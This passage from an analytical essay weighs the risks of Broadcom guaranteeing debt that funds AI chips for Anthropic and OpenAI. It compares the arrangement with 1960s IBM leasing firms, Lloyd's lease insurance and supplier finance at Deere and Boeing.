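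The telecom companies had also built far more capacity than anyone used, and much of their fibre-optic cable carried no traffic for years. AI labs, by contrast, have had too little computing capacity for most of 2026. That could change before the chips arrive, and there were reports of unsold Nvidia servers in late November.

### The computer-leasing companies of the 1960s

Michael Burry, an investor who has criticised how technology companies account for their chips, has reportedly drawn a comparison with the computer-leasing companies of the 1960s. They borrowed money to buy IBM's System/360 computers and rented them out for less than IBM charged. They could charge less partly because they assumed a longer life for the machines than IBM did, in some cases ten years.

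In 1970 IBM announced a better range of computers, System/370, and its older machines lost value. A leasing company that had bought a $1 million computer and spread the cost over ten years would have valued it at $600,000 after four. If the new range cut the resale price to $300,000, the computer would have been worth half of what the company had it valued at.

The comparison with IBM applies to the chips as security for a loan, since IBM didn't guarantee the leasing companies' debts. As with IBM's machines, a chip's value also depends on what its maker sells next. Broadcom's position is more unusual than IBM's was, because each better chip it develops with OpenAI or Google could lower the price of the older chips securing debt it has guaranteed.

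The two cases differ in their leases. The leasing companies often rented out their machines for only a few years at a time, so they needed a second or third customer to make their money back. Anthropic's five-year lease in the June deal is meant to repay most or all of the debt by itself.

A closer match for Broadcom's guarantee is the insurance that underwriters at Lloyd's of London sold to computer leasing companies in the 1970s, which covered them against customers ending their leases early. The policies covered many separate customers, but when IBM brought out cheaper computers towards the end of the decade, many of them gave up their old ones together, and Lloyd's lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co sees a similar concentration in AI financing, which he told Reuters amounts to a "concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough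 to support it.

### The case for Broadcom's approach

Epoch AI makes the best independent case for these deals. Outside investors provide the money, and Broadcom's credit makes the borrowing cheaper. Epoch AI emphasizes the $4.5 billion that investors lent in June without Broadcom's backing, because those lenders were willing to rely on Anthropic and the racks alone. Lucent's customers depended much more on Lucent's own money.

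These lenders have so far benefited from Anthropic's growth. Epoch AI notes that investors arranged much of the financing for Anthropic's chips and data centres in early 2026, before its revenue rose sharply. Annualised revenue went from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May, so a lender who had refused to count on that growth would have been too cautious. OpenAI's revenue, however, had stopped growing by November, so its lenders can't draw the same reassurance from recent months.

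Investors also seem to think some risk remains when a supplier supports a project. Google backed the rent at Lake Mariner, one of Anthropic's data-centre sites, in return for rights to buy shares in the developer, but the debt still pays 7.75% interest. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are charging for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's support.

Defenders of the financing also point to the leases, because debt backed by a fixed rent is easier to judge than a loan to a company that only hopes to find customers. But Winstar's creditors had contracts too, and if the borrower fails, a contract gives lenders only a claim on the failed company.

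Hock Tan of Broadcom and Jon Gray of Blackstone both defend the October deal by pointing to demand. Tan said the need for AI computing was growing "at an extraordinary pace", and Gray called it an enormous opportunity for lenders. Both men's companies profit from the deals, but the high rents for Nvidia's older chips support their argument. If demand stays that strong, Broadcom's support mainly brings forward purchases the labs would have made anyway, but if it weakens, Broadcom will have helped pay for some purchases that were mistakes.

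Supplier finance is also common in other industries. Caterpillar and Deere both own finance companies that lend to buyers of their machinery, and Boeing sometimes helps airlines pay for aircraft. Few people see tractor sales on credit as a sign of false demand. But Deere's loans are spread over many farmers, and it can resell a repossessed tractor to another farmer. An airliner can fly for 20 years or more, and dozens of airlines may want it. Broadcom, by contrast, has made its promises for only one customer so far, and OpenAI would be the second.
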